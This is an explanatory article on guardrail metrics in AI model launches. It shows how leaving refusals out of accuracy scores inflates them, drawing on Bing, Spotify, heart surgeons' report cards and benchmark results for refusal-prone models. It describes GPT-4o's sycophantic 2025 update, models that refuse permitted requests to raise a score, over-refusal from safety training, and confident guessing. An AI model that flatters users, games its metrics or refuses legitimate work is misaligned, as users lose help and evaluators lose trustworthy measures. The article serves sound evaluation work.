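# Guardrail metrics with pre-set margins in AI model launches

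## Primary metrics, guardrail metrics and the decision to launch

A guardrail metric is a number that must not get worse by more than a stated limit when a team makes a change to improve some other number. Companies that run search engines and streaming services use such metrics routinely. The same reasoning applies to companies that offer AI models, since they also change their products often and judge each change largely by numbers. Suppose a team trains a new version of its model to get more answers right. The share of correct answers goes up, but the new version also declines more of the hard questions. The team can't tell from the share of correct answers alone whether users are better off. It also needs to measure refusals, and to have decided beforehand how large a rise it will accept.

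### Comparing a candidate with a baseline

The baseline is the model now in use, and the candidate is the changed model that may replace it. The change may be a new round of training or a one-line edit to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a company places before every conversation. Even small changes need testing. The essay *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users* points out that a line a developer adds for a few rare cases alters how the model processes every query.

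Testing usually starts offline. The team sends the same stored requests to both models and scores the replies. This takes few resources, the team can repeat it as often as it likes, and no user is exposed to a bad candidate. But stored requests only approximate what people will ask. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's offline evaluations as a proxy for how useful a model is to its users.

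A candidate that does well offline may go on to an A/B test, which is a randomized trial on live users. *Introduction and Motivation*, the opening chapter of a textbook by Kohavi, Tang and Xu (2020), describes the usual design. A computer randomly assigns each user to the control group, which gets the baseline, or the treatment group, which gets the candidate. Users who return get the same version as before. The company logs what both groups do and compares the groups on each metric.

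Random assignment lets the team attribute a difference between the groups to the change. The same chapter gives an example of what goes wrong without it. Subscribers to Microsoft's Office 365 who see more error messages and suffer more crashes are less likely to cancel, because heavy users run into more errors and also tend to stay. In a randomized trial, both groups contain about the same mix of heavy and light users, so a difference too large to be chance must come from the change.

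As of May 2025, OpenAI ran its A/B tests on a small number of users, after offline evaluations, hands-on testing by experts and safety checks. It looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two replies people preferred, and usage patterns.

### Why one metric usually decides

A trial of this kind can measure dozens of metrics, and some will rise while others fall. Spotify's *Risk-Aware Product Decisions in A/B Tests with Multiple Metrics* warns that decisions then tend to become ad hoc and to vary from one experiment to the next. If a team may declare success whenever any metric improves, each extra metric also raises the chance of declaring success by accident. With twenty independent metrics, each having a 5% chance of seeming to improve by accident, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

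The common remedy is to choose one primary metric before the trial. This is the number that the change is meant to improve, and the launch decision is based mainly on it. Kohavi, Tang and Xu call a measure of an experiment's objective an "overall evaluation criterion", and they strongly recommend having a single one, possibly combining several quantities. It has to respond within the week or two that an experiment lasts, and the company has to believe that improving it serves the company's long-term goals. These two requirements can conflict. Profit, for instance, responds quickly, but a firm can raise it for a while just by raising prices.

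A single metric also gives a large staff a definite goal. At Bing, Microsoft's search engine, several hundred people on the relevance team work to improve one such metric by 2% a year. With so much effort directed at one number, it matters very much whether that number can go up for the wrong reasons.

### The Bing bug

A primary metric can improve when the product gets worse, and the best-known example comes from Bing. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment in which a bug caused Bing to show one group of users very poor search results. Distinct queries per user rose by more than 10%, and revenue per user by more than 30%. These were the short-term metrics closest to the two main long-term goals of Bing's senior managers at the time, a bigger share of all searches and more revenue per search.

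People who did not find what they wanted typed another query. They also clicked more advertisements, because the advertisements had become more useful relative to the bad search results. Such users would gradually switch to a competitor, but an experiment of ordinary length ends too early to show this.

Kohavi and colleagues then took the query count apart. The number of distinct queries in a month is a product:

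users per month × sessions per user × distinct queries per session

A session is a stretch of searching that ends after 30 minutes without activity. In an A/B test, the experimenters decide how many users go into each group, so the number of users can't show whether a change helped. More queries per session may mean that people are struggling, while fewer may mean that they have given up. The experimenters concluded that Bing should try to reduce queries per session, provided people still complete their task. Sessions per user, the remaining factor, rises when satisfied people come back, and Bing made it a key part of its evaluation criterion.

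Their advice on revenue is the most relevant to AI launches. They wrote that revenue per user should not serve as the criterion "without other constraints", and that Bing should seek to raise revenue without harming measures of engagement such as sessions per user. Those engagement measures act as guardrail metrics, although the advice does not call them that.

In a second Bing experiment, in 2012, a developer tried a longer title line for advertisements, and within hours an automatic alert went off because revenue was suspiciously high. As *Introduction and Motivation* recounts, this gain was real. Revenue rose by 12%, worth over $100 million a year in the United States alone, and the main measures of user experience did not get significantly worse. The bug had raised revenue by much more than this good idea did, so the other metrics were needed to distinguish the two.

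### What a guardrail metric is, and what it is not

A guardrail metric is a second metric that a change need not improve but must not worsen by more than an allowed margin if it is to launch. The team sets this margin before seeing any results. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024), the research paper behind Spotify's post, gives the example of an experiment meant to increase the minutes of music that people play. Podcast minutes serve as the guardrail, so that the team does not mistake a shift from podcasts to music for growth. Spotify's *What is a Guardrail Metric?* lists other possible guardrails, including crash rates, app start time, and how often customers contact support.

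In AI, "guardrails" also often means safety filters, which are software that inspects requests and replies during a conversation and blocks some of them. Splunk's *What Is a Guardrail in AI?*, a software vendor's guide, says such a filter has 50 to 200 milliseconds to act, and a false alarm means a blocked user. OpenAI used the word more loosely in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, where it promised more guardrails to increase honesty and transparency in its model's behaviour. A guardrail metric, by contrast, measures a whole model over many requests and can stop a launch. A change to a safety filter may also affect a guardrail metric. If a team tightens its filter, it will probably see more refusals, and the refusal rate may then breach its margin.

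A guardrail metric also differs from a second goal. If Spotify wanted more podcast listening as well as more music listening, a change that raised music listening but left podcast minutes flat would achieve only half its purpose. With podcast minutes as a guardrail, the same change passes. A second goal makes the error discussed above more likely, because it gives the team another chance to succeed by luck, whereas a guardrail can only block a launch.

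A weighted score lets a large enough gain on one metric offset a loss on another, while a guardrail blocks any loss beyond its margin. Suppose a team scores models by the share of attempted requests answered correctly minus half the share of requests refused. If a candidate raises the first share by six percentage points and the second by ten, its score rises by one point (6 − 5) and it launches. A guardrail that allowed refusals to rise by at most two points would have stopped the launch, however large the gain in accuracy.

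*Introduction and Motivation* treats a guardrail and a very heavy weight in a combined score as equivalent in an extreme case. Its example is a cruise ship, where passenger safety deserves so much weight that no improvement in the food could make up for a loss of safety, so one may as well call safety a guardrail. This is right for safety, where the tolerable loss is zero, but not for a guardrail with a margin of two points. With a very heavy weight on refusals, a rise of half a point would rule out a candidate, while the guardrail allows that rise without penalty.

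### A launch rule for refusals

A team might allow a candidate to launch only if its success given attempt is higher than the baseline's and its refusal rate is at most two percentage points above the baseline's. Success given attempt is the share of attempted requests that the model answers correctly. The refusal rate is the share of a stated set of requests that it declines to answer. The two-point margin is an absolute difference, so if the baseline refuses 5% of requests, the candidate may refuse up to 7%, a relative increase of 40%.

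Suppose the baseline answers 80% of its attempted requests correctly. A candidate with 83% and a refusal rate of 6% may launch. One with 88% and a refusal rate of 9% may not, although its primary metric is far better. A third that stays at 80% and cuts refusals to 3% also fails the rule, which might seem harsh, but the team set out to improve success given attempt, and the guardrail gives no credit for doing better than required. (These verdicts take the measured percentages at face value. Real measurements contain random error, and a proper test has to allow for it.)

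The two metrics are paired because success given attempt excludes refused requests, so a model can raise it by declining requests it would have got wrong. Spotify's *Lesson 4*, part of a course on experiments, describes the same problem in ordinary software. A team measures response speed only for requests that succeed. Timeouts then quadruple, and the speed metric improves while the service gets worse, because requests that time out are excluded. The lesson recommends keeping the filtered metric and pairing it with an unfiltered guardrail, the success rate over all requests.

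Companies disagree about what should follow a breach. Under the rule above, a breach blocks the launch. In *AgentX* (2026), an account of AI agents that run A/B tests on a recommender system, a breach sends the change to a human reviewer, and a change with a large benefit can still launch despite moderately worsening a guardrail metric. Spotify likewise leaves the decision to the team. This lets good changes launch when they narrowly miss the limit, but it also lets people who have seen an attractive result argue for an exception, which setting the margin in advance is supposed to prevent.

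### Gaming that nobody intends

To game a metric is to raise it without improving what it is meant to measure. In a launch process, teams probably do this more often by accident than on purpose. A team tries many changes and keeps those that score best. If some of the changes happen to make the model refuse more, and refusing more raises the score, the team will tend to keep them. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the general principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

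*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several ways this can happen. Some involve an opponent who exploits the metric, but the most basic one requires only selection. In this case, the metric is M = G + ξ, where G is the real goal and ξ is the gap between the metric and the goal. A candidate with a very high M probably has a high G, but it probably also has a high ξ, so selecting on M selects for both.

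How much harm this does depends on the gap. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, look only at cases where M exceeds some threshold m, and ask what happens to the expected goal as m grows. Let G and ξ both follow bell curves centred on zero, with variances a and b and covariance c, and let a be larger than b. The expected goal then approaches

m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

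With a = 4, b = 1 and c = 0, this is four-fifths of m. The score overstates the candidate's improvement, but most of it is real, and they call this case benign. In their other model, extreme gaps are much more common than under a bell curve, and large gaps tend to occur with low values of the goal. As the threshold rises in this model, the expected value of the goal falls towards its minimum.

Refusals could plausibly resemble the bad case. A model that declines all but the easiest requests may score close to 100% on success given attempt while being nearly useless, and real gains in skill seldom raise the score that much. However, these results describe unlimited selection, and a team that picks the best of twenty candidates is selecting only mildly. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users* compares the process to evolution, in which only the updates that improve the metric survive,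 but it estimates the selection pressure at one bit of information per proposed update and doubts that this has shaped models much so far. That estimate covers only live trials, and a team can also select offline by scoring many variants for each one it tests on users.

In April 2025, OpenAI launched an update to its GPT‑4o model that had good test results but made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive acts. By OpenAI's account, the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the evaluations and the A/B test and launched the update, then began to withdraw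 it within days. Its launch process had no evaluation for sycophancy, so it had no sycophancy metric for which it could have set a margin.

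## How refusing hard cases raises a score

A model's success given attempt can rise even though the model has become no better at anything. The argument has three premises:

1. The metric leaves out refused requests.
2. The model succeeds less often on hard requests than on other requests.
3. The change makes the model refuse more of the hard requests.

If all three are true, the score rises even when the candidate is exactly as skilled as the baseline. A class average rises in the same way if the weakest pupils miss the exam.

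### A worked example

Suppose a team tests a baseline model and a candidate on 1,000 requests, 700 easy and 300 hard. The baseline attempts all of them. It gets 90% of the easy ones right (630) and 40% of the hard ones (120), so it scores 750 out of 1,000, or 75%. The candidate is just as accurate on the easy and hard requests it attempts, but it refuses 200 of the hard ones. It still gets 630 easy requests right, plus 40 of the 100 hard ones it attempts. Because the score leaves out refusals, the candidate gets 670 out of 800, or 83.75%.

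The primary metric rose by 8.75 percentage points, which most teams would consider excellent, but total success, the share of all requests answered correctly, fell from 75% to 67%. Of the 200 people whose requests the candidate refuses, the baseline would have given 80 a right answer and 120 a wrong one. Some of those 120 may be better off with a refusal.

The gain disappears if any premise is false. If the metric counted refusals as failures, the candidate would score 67%, below the baseline. If the model did as well on hard requests as on easy ones, leaving out some hard requests would not change the average. If the candidate refused 200 requests at random (about 140 easy and 60 hard), it would still score 75%. Refusing 200 easy requests instead would lower its score to 71.25%.

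Success given attempt leaves out refusals by definition. Evidence suggests that models often refuse the requests they are worse at. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, asked several models to state their confidence in each answer. The models were consistently overconfident, but the answers they were more confident about were more often right. A model that refuses when it is unsure will therefore tend to refuse requests on which it does worse than average.

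### One model, two instructions

Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, ran an experiment very close to this example. They tested GPT-5 mini on questions from PopQA, a set of factual questions that emphasizes obscure subjects. They ran the model once with no special instructions and once with an instruction to reply "I don't know" when it was uncertain. Because the model was the same, any difference in the score had to come from the instruction.

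Without the instruction, the model answered 97% of the questions and got 47% of those right. With it, the model answered 29% and got 78% of those right. The share of all questions it answered correctly fell by half, from about 45% to about 23%.

The experimenters then made the model guess at the questions it had declined. Their figures imply that about 36% of these guesses were right, so the declined questions were harder than average, but many of the refusals had withheld a right answer. Counting these guesses, the model got about 48% of all the questions right, close to the 45% it got right without the instruction. Its score had therefore risen by 31 points with hardly any change in its knowledge.

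The same instruction had a more extreme effect on Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta. With the instruction, the model answered two questions in a thousand and got 88% of those right, give or take 11 points, compared with 32% without it. This was the best result in the comparison if judged only by success given attempt, although nobody could use a model that answers so rarely.

### The most that added refusals can yield

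A team that sees its score rise along with its refusal rate will want to know how much of the rise the refusals could explain. The calculation needs four quantities, each a share between 0 and 1:

- r is the baseline's refusal rate.
- a is the baseline's success given attempt.
- m is the rise in the refusal rate.
- q is the success rate that the newly refused requests would have had.

As a share of all requests, the baseline attempts 1 − r and gets a(1 − r) right. The candidate attempts 1 − r − m. If its skill is the same, it loses only the right answers among the newly refused requests, which come to qm. Its success given attempt is therefore

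[a(1 − r) − qm] / (1 − r − m)

Subtracting a leaves

gain = m(a − q) / (1 − r − m)

With m = 0.2, a = 0.75, q = 0.4 and r = 0, this gives the 8.75 points in the worked example. Total success falls by qm, which is 8 points here.

The gain is largest when q is zero, which means that the baseline would have got every newly refused request wrong. Suppose the baseline refuses nothing and scores 75%, and the refusal rate rises by two percentage points. If the baseline would have got 40% of the refused requests right, the score rises by 0.71 points. If it would have got them all wrong, the score rises by 1.53 points, the most that these refusals can add. A larger improvement might also reflect a real gain in skill, random error, or a change in the mix of requests between the two tests.

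The ceiling can also be applied to the candidates that the earlier launch rule accepted and rejected. The baseline refused 5% of requests and scored 80%. The accepted candidate refused 6% and scored 83%. Its one extra point of refusals can account for at most 0.85 points of the gain, so at least two of the three points came from elsewhere. The rejected candidate refused 9% and scored 88%. Its extra refusals can account for at most 3.5 of the eight points it gained, so more than half of its improvement came from elsewhere. It was still rejected because the guardrail limits how many more people get refused, whatever the cause of the gain, though one may reasonably find this too strict.

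The ceiling also depends on the baseline's refusal rate. Dividing by 1 − r − m makes little difference when refusals are rare. But if the baseline already refuses half of all requests, a two-point rise in the refusal rate can lift a score of 75% by as much as 3.1 points, about twice as much as when it refuses nothing. The same margin therefore protects less against gaming when a product already refuses many requests.

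The formula assumes that the candidate refuses everything the baseline refused, plus some additional requests. A candidate can also swap refusals, answering some easy requests that the baseline refused and refusing hard ones instead. Its score can then rise by more than the formula allows, even if its refusal rate doesn't rise.

### Coverage and risk

Researchers have long studied this trade-off as selective prediction, in which a model may decline to answer. They call declining because of uncertainty "abstention", but the arithmetic is the same if a model refuses for another reason. Coverage, or the attempt rate, is the share of questions the model answers. Risk is the share of those answers that are wrong, or one minus success given attempt. In the worked example, coverage falls from 100% to 80% and risk falls from 25% to 16.25%.

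A model that can rank its answers by confidence has a curve of such pairs. It can answer only the question it is surest of, then the two it is surest of, and so on up to all of them, with a risk at each step. If its confidence is any guide to correctness, risk generally rises with coverage. Zong and colleagues tried many instructions on GPT-5 mini and found that the results lay close to a single curve, with fewer errors among the answers when the model abstained more. A team that tried all these instructions and kept the one with the best success given attempt would end up at the cautious end of that curve.

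Two common methods compare models fairly despite this. One averages the risk over all levels of coverage, which gives the area under the risk–coverage curve. The other compares models at the same coverage, as *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) does for models trained to abstain. In the worked example, the team could drop the baseline's 200 least confident answers and score it on the remaining 800. If those 200 were all hard requests, the baseline would score 83.75%, the same as the candidate.

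Comparing at equal coverage can also change which method looks better. In their prompt, Zong and colleagues ask the model for a confidence score, state the points for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and add some principles about honesty. With this prompt, GPT-5 mini's risk fell from 53% to 36%, and its coverage fell to 56%. A much simpler method, ranking the model's answers by stated confidence and keeping the top 56%, lowered risk to 32%. On the two other models they tested, the prompt did better than ranking at equal coverage. So the prompt has some merit, but its large apparent gain over the plain model is a poor measure of that merit.

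Coverage can differ widely between current models. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 194 multiple-choice questions on Arctic science, with abstention as one of the choices. Each question came in two versions, one of which had no right option. Counting only the questions each model answered, ChatGPT Astra had the highest accuracy, at 54% over both versions, and the other seven models had between 26% and 38%. But Astra abstained on 63% of the questions that had a right option, while ChatGPT 5.6 Sol abstained on 0.2%. Based on the published rates, Astra chose the right option about 34% of the time when there was one, and Sol about 58%.

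These figures do not settle which model is better for the job. Astra correctly abstained more often, by 11 points, when the right option was missing. Experts in Arctic science had not reviewed the questions, so some may have been faulty, and abstaining on a faulty question is not a failure. But the 54% alone does not show that Astra declined most of the questions it could have answered.

### When fewer answers may be better

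A model that refuses more is not always worse. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, Wei and colleagues' set of 4,326 short factual questions. A grader marks each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Success given attempt | 46% | 24% |

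The last row comes from dividing 22 by 48 and 24 by 99. By success given attempt, gpt-5-thinking-mini is nearly twice as good, although its total success is slightly lower.

Many people would still prefer gpt-5-thinking-mini. Its share of right answers is two percentage points lower, but its share of wrong answers is 49 points lower. A person who gets a wrong answer usually can't tell that it is wrong and may act on it, whereas a person who gets no answer can look elsewhere. OpenAI also states that errors are worse than abstentions. If a right answer earns one point and an abstention earns none, gpt-5-thinking-mini scores higher as long as the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 0.04 points. In the worked example, the candidate scores higher only if the penalty is more than two-thirds of a point.

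The two cases differ because of q. If the two OpenAI models knew the same amount, the extra questions that gpt-5-thinking-mini declined would have had a success rate of about 4%, against 40% in the worked example. They probably don't know exactly the same things, so this is only a rough guide. When refusals fall almost entirely on would-be errors, users lose very few correct answers. Older models were less precise about which questions they declined. In the tests by Wei and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a higher success given attempt than GPT-4o, 44.5% against 38%, but it got only 29% of all questions right, compared with 38% for GPT-4o. It avoided 25 percentage points of wrong answers but gave up nine points of right ones.

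Judging launches by success given attempt encourages refusing, but judging them by total success encourages guessing, because a wild guess is occasionally right and an honest "I don't know" never scores. In OpenAI's example, a model that doesn't know somebody's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of scoring a point if it guesses a date, and no chance if it abstains. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the paper behind OpenAI's post, that most evaluations reward guessing in this way, and that this is one reason models continue to state falsehoods with confidence.

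### Which scores reward abstention

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, tried to avoid both faults. Their benchmark has 6,000 factual questions in fields such as law, health and software, and they tell each model to answer only if it is confident. They report three scores:

- Omniscience Index = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions
- accuracy = correct / all questions
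- hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

Accuracy here is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model either gets wrong or declines to answer. It differs from risk, which is the share of wrong answers among all the answers given.

The two models in the worked example fare very differently under the scores. The last column, which ignores partially correct answers, shows when refusing one more request improves each score.

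| Score | Baseline | Candidate | A further refusal helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success given attempt | 75% | 83.75% | if the request's chance of success is below the model's average |
| Omniscience Index | 50 | 54 | if that chance is below 50% |
| Hallucination rate (lower is better) | 100% | 39% | always |
| Accuracy | 75% | 67% | never |

The index subtracts one point for each wrong answer, so a model breaks even on a question it has a 50% chance of getting right and should abstain if its chance is lower. The penalty follows a proposal by Wei and colleagues, who left its size open. With a penalty of nine points, a model should answer only if it is at least 90% sure. Success given attempt has no fixed threshold like this. Better models have higher averages, so they can gain by refusing more requests. A model that scores 95% can raise its score by refusing requests it would get right 90%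 of the time.

The hallucination rate is the easiest of these scores to improve by refusing. If a model declines a question it would have got wrong, the number of errors falls. If it declines one it would have got right, the number of errors stays the same, but the question is added to the denominator, so the rate still falls. In the 2025 results, the hallucination rate was 26% for Claude 4.5 Haiku and 81% for GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting. Yet Haiku answered only 16% of the questions correctly, while GPT-5 answered 39% correctly. Their index scores work out much closer, at about −6 for Haiku and −10 for GPT-5.

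Jackson and colleagues also point out a weakness of the index. A model that abstains from every question scores zero, which would have ranked it fourth among the 36 models they tested. They considered this rare in practice, since even the model that abstained most attempted 42% of the questions.

Scores have risen a lot since then. In the October 2026 version of the test, the index has become the Net Score. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists Gemini 4 Carbon first with 54, so a model that refused every question would now be far behind the leaders. Each of the three scores has a different leader. Claude Fable 5.1 is the most accurate, with 68%. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, but is not in the top three on either of the other two scores. A company could call any of these three models the best, depending on which score it chose as its primary metric.

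### Safety scores and surgeons' report cards

Safety tests have the same problem. A common measure is the share of unsafe requests that a model answers, so a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score of 0%. *Know Your Limits*, a survey of research on abstention by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), lists a companion measure, the share of safe requests that a model refuses. The same model would score 100% on that measure, the worst possible result.

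Training often pushes models toward refusing too much. Wen and colleagues review studies in which adding a small number of safety examples to the training data made models less harmful without reducing their general abilities, but adding too many made them overly defensive. A team that measured only unsafe replies would see no reason to stop adding examples.

People can respond to such a score deliberately, as US heart surgeons did in the 1990s. New York began publishing each hospital's death rate for coronary bypass surgery in December 1990, and Pennsylvania followed in November 1992. Both states also published figures for individual surgeons. These "report cards" covered only patients who had the operation, so patients whom surgeons turned away did not count. The states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but a surgeon examining a patient can see risks that are missing from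 the records.

*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) compared elderly patients in the two states with those elsewhere between 1987 and 1994. Among patients who had the operation, deaths within a year fell by about one percentage point relative to other states, but these patients had also been healthier before surgery. Their average hospital costs in the year before the operation, which the study used to gauge how ill they were, fell by 4% to 5% relative to other states. Heart-attack patients, whom hospitals can't easily turn away, showed no such decline.

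Dranove and colleagues therefore checked the effect on the whole system by tracking heart-attack patients, whether or not they had surgery. Among the sicker patients, those who had been in hospital during the previous year, readmissions for heart failure rose by about two percentage points, on a base of roughly 9%. Deaths in this group rose significantly under one assumption about when the report cards took effect, but not under the other. The researchers also cite a survey in which 63% of heart surgeons admitted accepting only healthier candidates for bypass surgery because of the report cards.

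Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues (2026), however, review the evidence in *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery* and conclude that publishing results probably brought modest improvements in care. They cite a New York study in which the risk-adjusted death rate for bypass surgery fell from 4.17% to 2.45% between 1989 and 1992. They also call the avoidance of high-risk patients the most consistently documented side effect. A hospital may improve its care and turn away difficult cases at the same time, and the death rate among operated patients can't show how much each contributed. Dranove and colleagues saw a potential flaw in report cards that cover only patients who had an operation. They called for research on whether newer state programmes, which report on patients with a given illness, avoid the problem.

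## Whether a refusal should count as a failure

An AI team can prevent refusals from inflating its primary metric by including refused requests in the count. Similarly, surgeons can't improve a published death rate by turning patients away if the state reports on everyone who has the illness, whether or not they had surgery. If every refusal scores zero, refusing more can never raise the score, so a guardrail on refusals might seem unnecessary.

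### Three ways to score a refusal

A team can leave refusals out and report success given attempt, which measures how good the model's answers are when it gives any. It can instead count refusals as failures and report total success, which measures how often a person who sends a request gets a right answer from this model. If the product passes refused requests to a fallback model, the team can also score the fallback's answers to measure how often the product's users get a right answer from either model.

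*LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) says that scoring refusals as zero measures the model as deployed, while excluding them measures the model when it does not refuse. This is a fair description for a product without a fallback. *DISCERN* (2026), a test of AI agents on scientific tasks, treats all three scores as separate quantities.

A model's score can depend heavily on how refusals are counted. SRE Bench tests site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Fable 5.1 refused at some point on 195 of the benchmark's 262 tasks, and a fallback model took over. The published percentages imply that Fable 5.1 passed 28 of the other 67 tasks and that the fallback runs added 32 passes. Its score is 41.8% with refusals left out (28 of 67), 10.7% with refusals counted as failures (28 of 262),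 and 22.9% with the fallback's passes included (60 of 262).

Sometimes the testing software's default settings determine whether a refusal counts as a failure. *Fallbacks*, a documentation page for the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation tool Inspect, warns that a refusal typically scores zero by default and then looks the same as a genuine failure. Users have to switch on an error message or a fallback to change this.

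### What clinical trials do

Medical researchers long ago faced a similar choice about how to count patients who stop treatment. Suppose researchers give 1,000 patients a useless drug and another 1,000 a placebo, and 100 people die in each group. In the drug group, 200 frail patients stop treatment because of side effects, and 40 of them die. Among the 800 who continue, 60 die, or 7.5%. If the researchers compare only these 800 with the placebo group, where 10% died, the useless drug seems to prevent a quarter of deaths.

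Intention-to-treat analysis avoids this error by counting every patient in the group they were randomly assigned to, including patients who never took a pill. Random assignment made the two groups alike, and removing the dropouts from one group would undo that.

Counting refusals as failures follows the same principle as intention-to-treat analysis. The team compares the baseline and the candidate on all of the same requests, so refusing a request doesn't remove it from the comparison. The analogy isn't exact, because researchers can still record whether a patient who quits a drug lives or dies, but a refused request produces no answer to mark. Scoring it as zero is therefore an assumption about what a refusal is worth. Where the product has a fallback, scoring the fallback's answer is arguably closer to intention-to-treat, because patients who quit one drug often take another, and the analysis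 counts their outcomes whatever they took.

Intention-to-treat also has a limited purpose, which is to estimate the effect of prescribing a drug. That effect is smaller than the drug's effect on people who take it as prescribed. Similarly, a researcher who wants to know what a model is capable of can legitimately leave refusals out, as long as nobody reads the result as a measure of the product.

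### The tests of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with safeguards that meant anyone testing it had to decide whether to count a refusal as a failure. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, explains that separate classifiers screened each prompt for questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or AI engineering. In Anthropic's own apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the flagged prompts. Developers who used Fable 5 through its API got a refusal instead, unless they turned on the fallback to Opus 4.8.

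These refusals came from deliberate safeguards against misuse, not from an attempt to win benchmarks, and under some scoring rules they greatly lowered Fable 5's scores. The tests show how much a score can change when only the treatment of refusals changes.

The largest published difference between scores with and without refusals counted as failures came from Vals AI, a company that tests models. According to Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 refused biology and cybersecurity questions so often that the company ran it with Opus 4.8 as a fallback. With the fallback, it scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, which was the second-best result. With refusals counted as failures, it scored 55.56% and ranked 94th. The 37.6-point difference is the share of questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 then got right. Fable 5 must therefore have refused between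 38% and 44% of the questions, and its score with refusals left out would be between 89% and 100%.

Yet the Vals Index, the company's overall score, fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%. It covers economically useful work, most of which evidently did not trigger the classifiers. A team that had fixed its primary metric but looked only at an index like this one would have seen a drop of about a fifth of a point. A small improvement in legal work, for example, would have offset that drop, even though scientists lost more than a third of the answers they asked for.

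A later change to the same product had a similarly narrow effect. Anthropic temporarily withdrew Fable 5, then re-released it with an additional cybersecurity classifier. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reports that the score on Mercor's own software engineering test fell by about ten points, to 54.8%, even though Opus 4.8 answered the blocked prompts. Nearly all of the loss was in debugging from the records of running systems, where the score fell from 69.67% to 50.33%. The score on Mercor's test of professional-services work hardly changed.

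### What the fallback hides

Artificial Analysis (2026), which tested Fable 5 before release in support of Anthropic, included the fallback's answers in its scores. Fable 5 came first on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index with 64.9, falling back to Opus 4.8 on about 8% of tasks. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many disciplines, the combined score was 53%, with fallback on 9% of questions. Opus 4.8 alone scored roughly 46%.

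Those figures leave some doubt about whether Fable 5 would lead on its own. If Opus 4.8 answered the refused questions correctly about as often as the rest, counting refusals as failures would lower the score from 53% to about 49%, still in the lead. If Opus 4.8 got all of them right, the score would fall to 44%, below Opus 4.8's own. That is unlikely, but nobody can rule it out from the combined score. The amount of fallback matters as much as the score, and Artificial Analysis published both.

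The refusal rate was much higher on *Agents' Last Exam*, a test of long professional tasks with results that a computer can check (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026). According to The Batch, Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks, sometimes partway through, and the software recorded the switch to Opus 4.8 in a separate log. The evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model had done which work.

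On the tasks that Fable 5 completed alone, it passed 22.8% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 23.8%. On the tasks that the safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8, the pass rate was 17.6%. Over everything, Fable 5 with its fallback passed 22.0% and GPT-5.5 passed 24.0%. GPT-5.5 did about equally well with and without the diverted tasks, so these were probably no harder than the others, and the lower pass rate reflects the weaker model that took over. Counting refusals as failures would have left Fable 5 with about 15%. (The figures are approximate. With 35% of tasks diverted, 22.8% and 17.6% would average 21.0%, not 22.0%.)

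Fable 5 was thus one point behind GPT-5.5, two points behind or nine points behind, depending on the rule.

### Why leaving refusals out makes comparison hard

In the worked example above, leaving refusals out made the candidate look better because it refused hard requests. Fable's classifiers screened requests by subject, so the requests it refused were not necessarily harder. *DISCERN* tested this by estimating each task's difficulty from other models' results. The tasks Fable refused were slightly harder on average (0.309 against 0.262), but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.47). Refusals depended far more on subject, as Fable refused every task in 12 of the 32 task families and none in another 16.

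Medical questions gave a similar result. Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, found that Fable 5 refused 17% of MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. It scored 79.7% when refusals counted as failures, well below the three other models, and 96.6% when refusals were left out, slightly above them. Of the 258 questions that Fable 5 refused or got wrong, all three other models answered 215 correctly. So most of the refused questions were not hard, and 96.6% is probably a fair estimate of what Fable 5 knew.

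Okonkwo and colleagues go further and conclude that Fable 5 equals or beats the other models on every benchmark they used. The evidence is weaker here, since they compare Fable 5's results on only the questions it answered with the other models' results on all the questions. On a harder set of specialist questions, only 13% of its misses were questions that all the others got right, so refusals there may well have removed difficult cases. On RareBench, a test of diagnosing rare diseases, Fable 5 refused 99.4% of 1,122 cases, which left six answers to score, too few to compare models.

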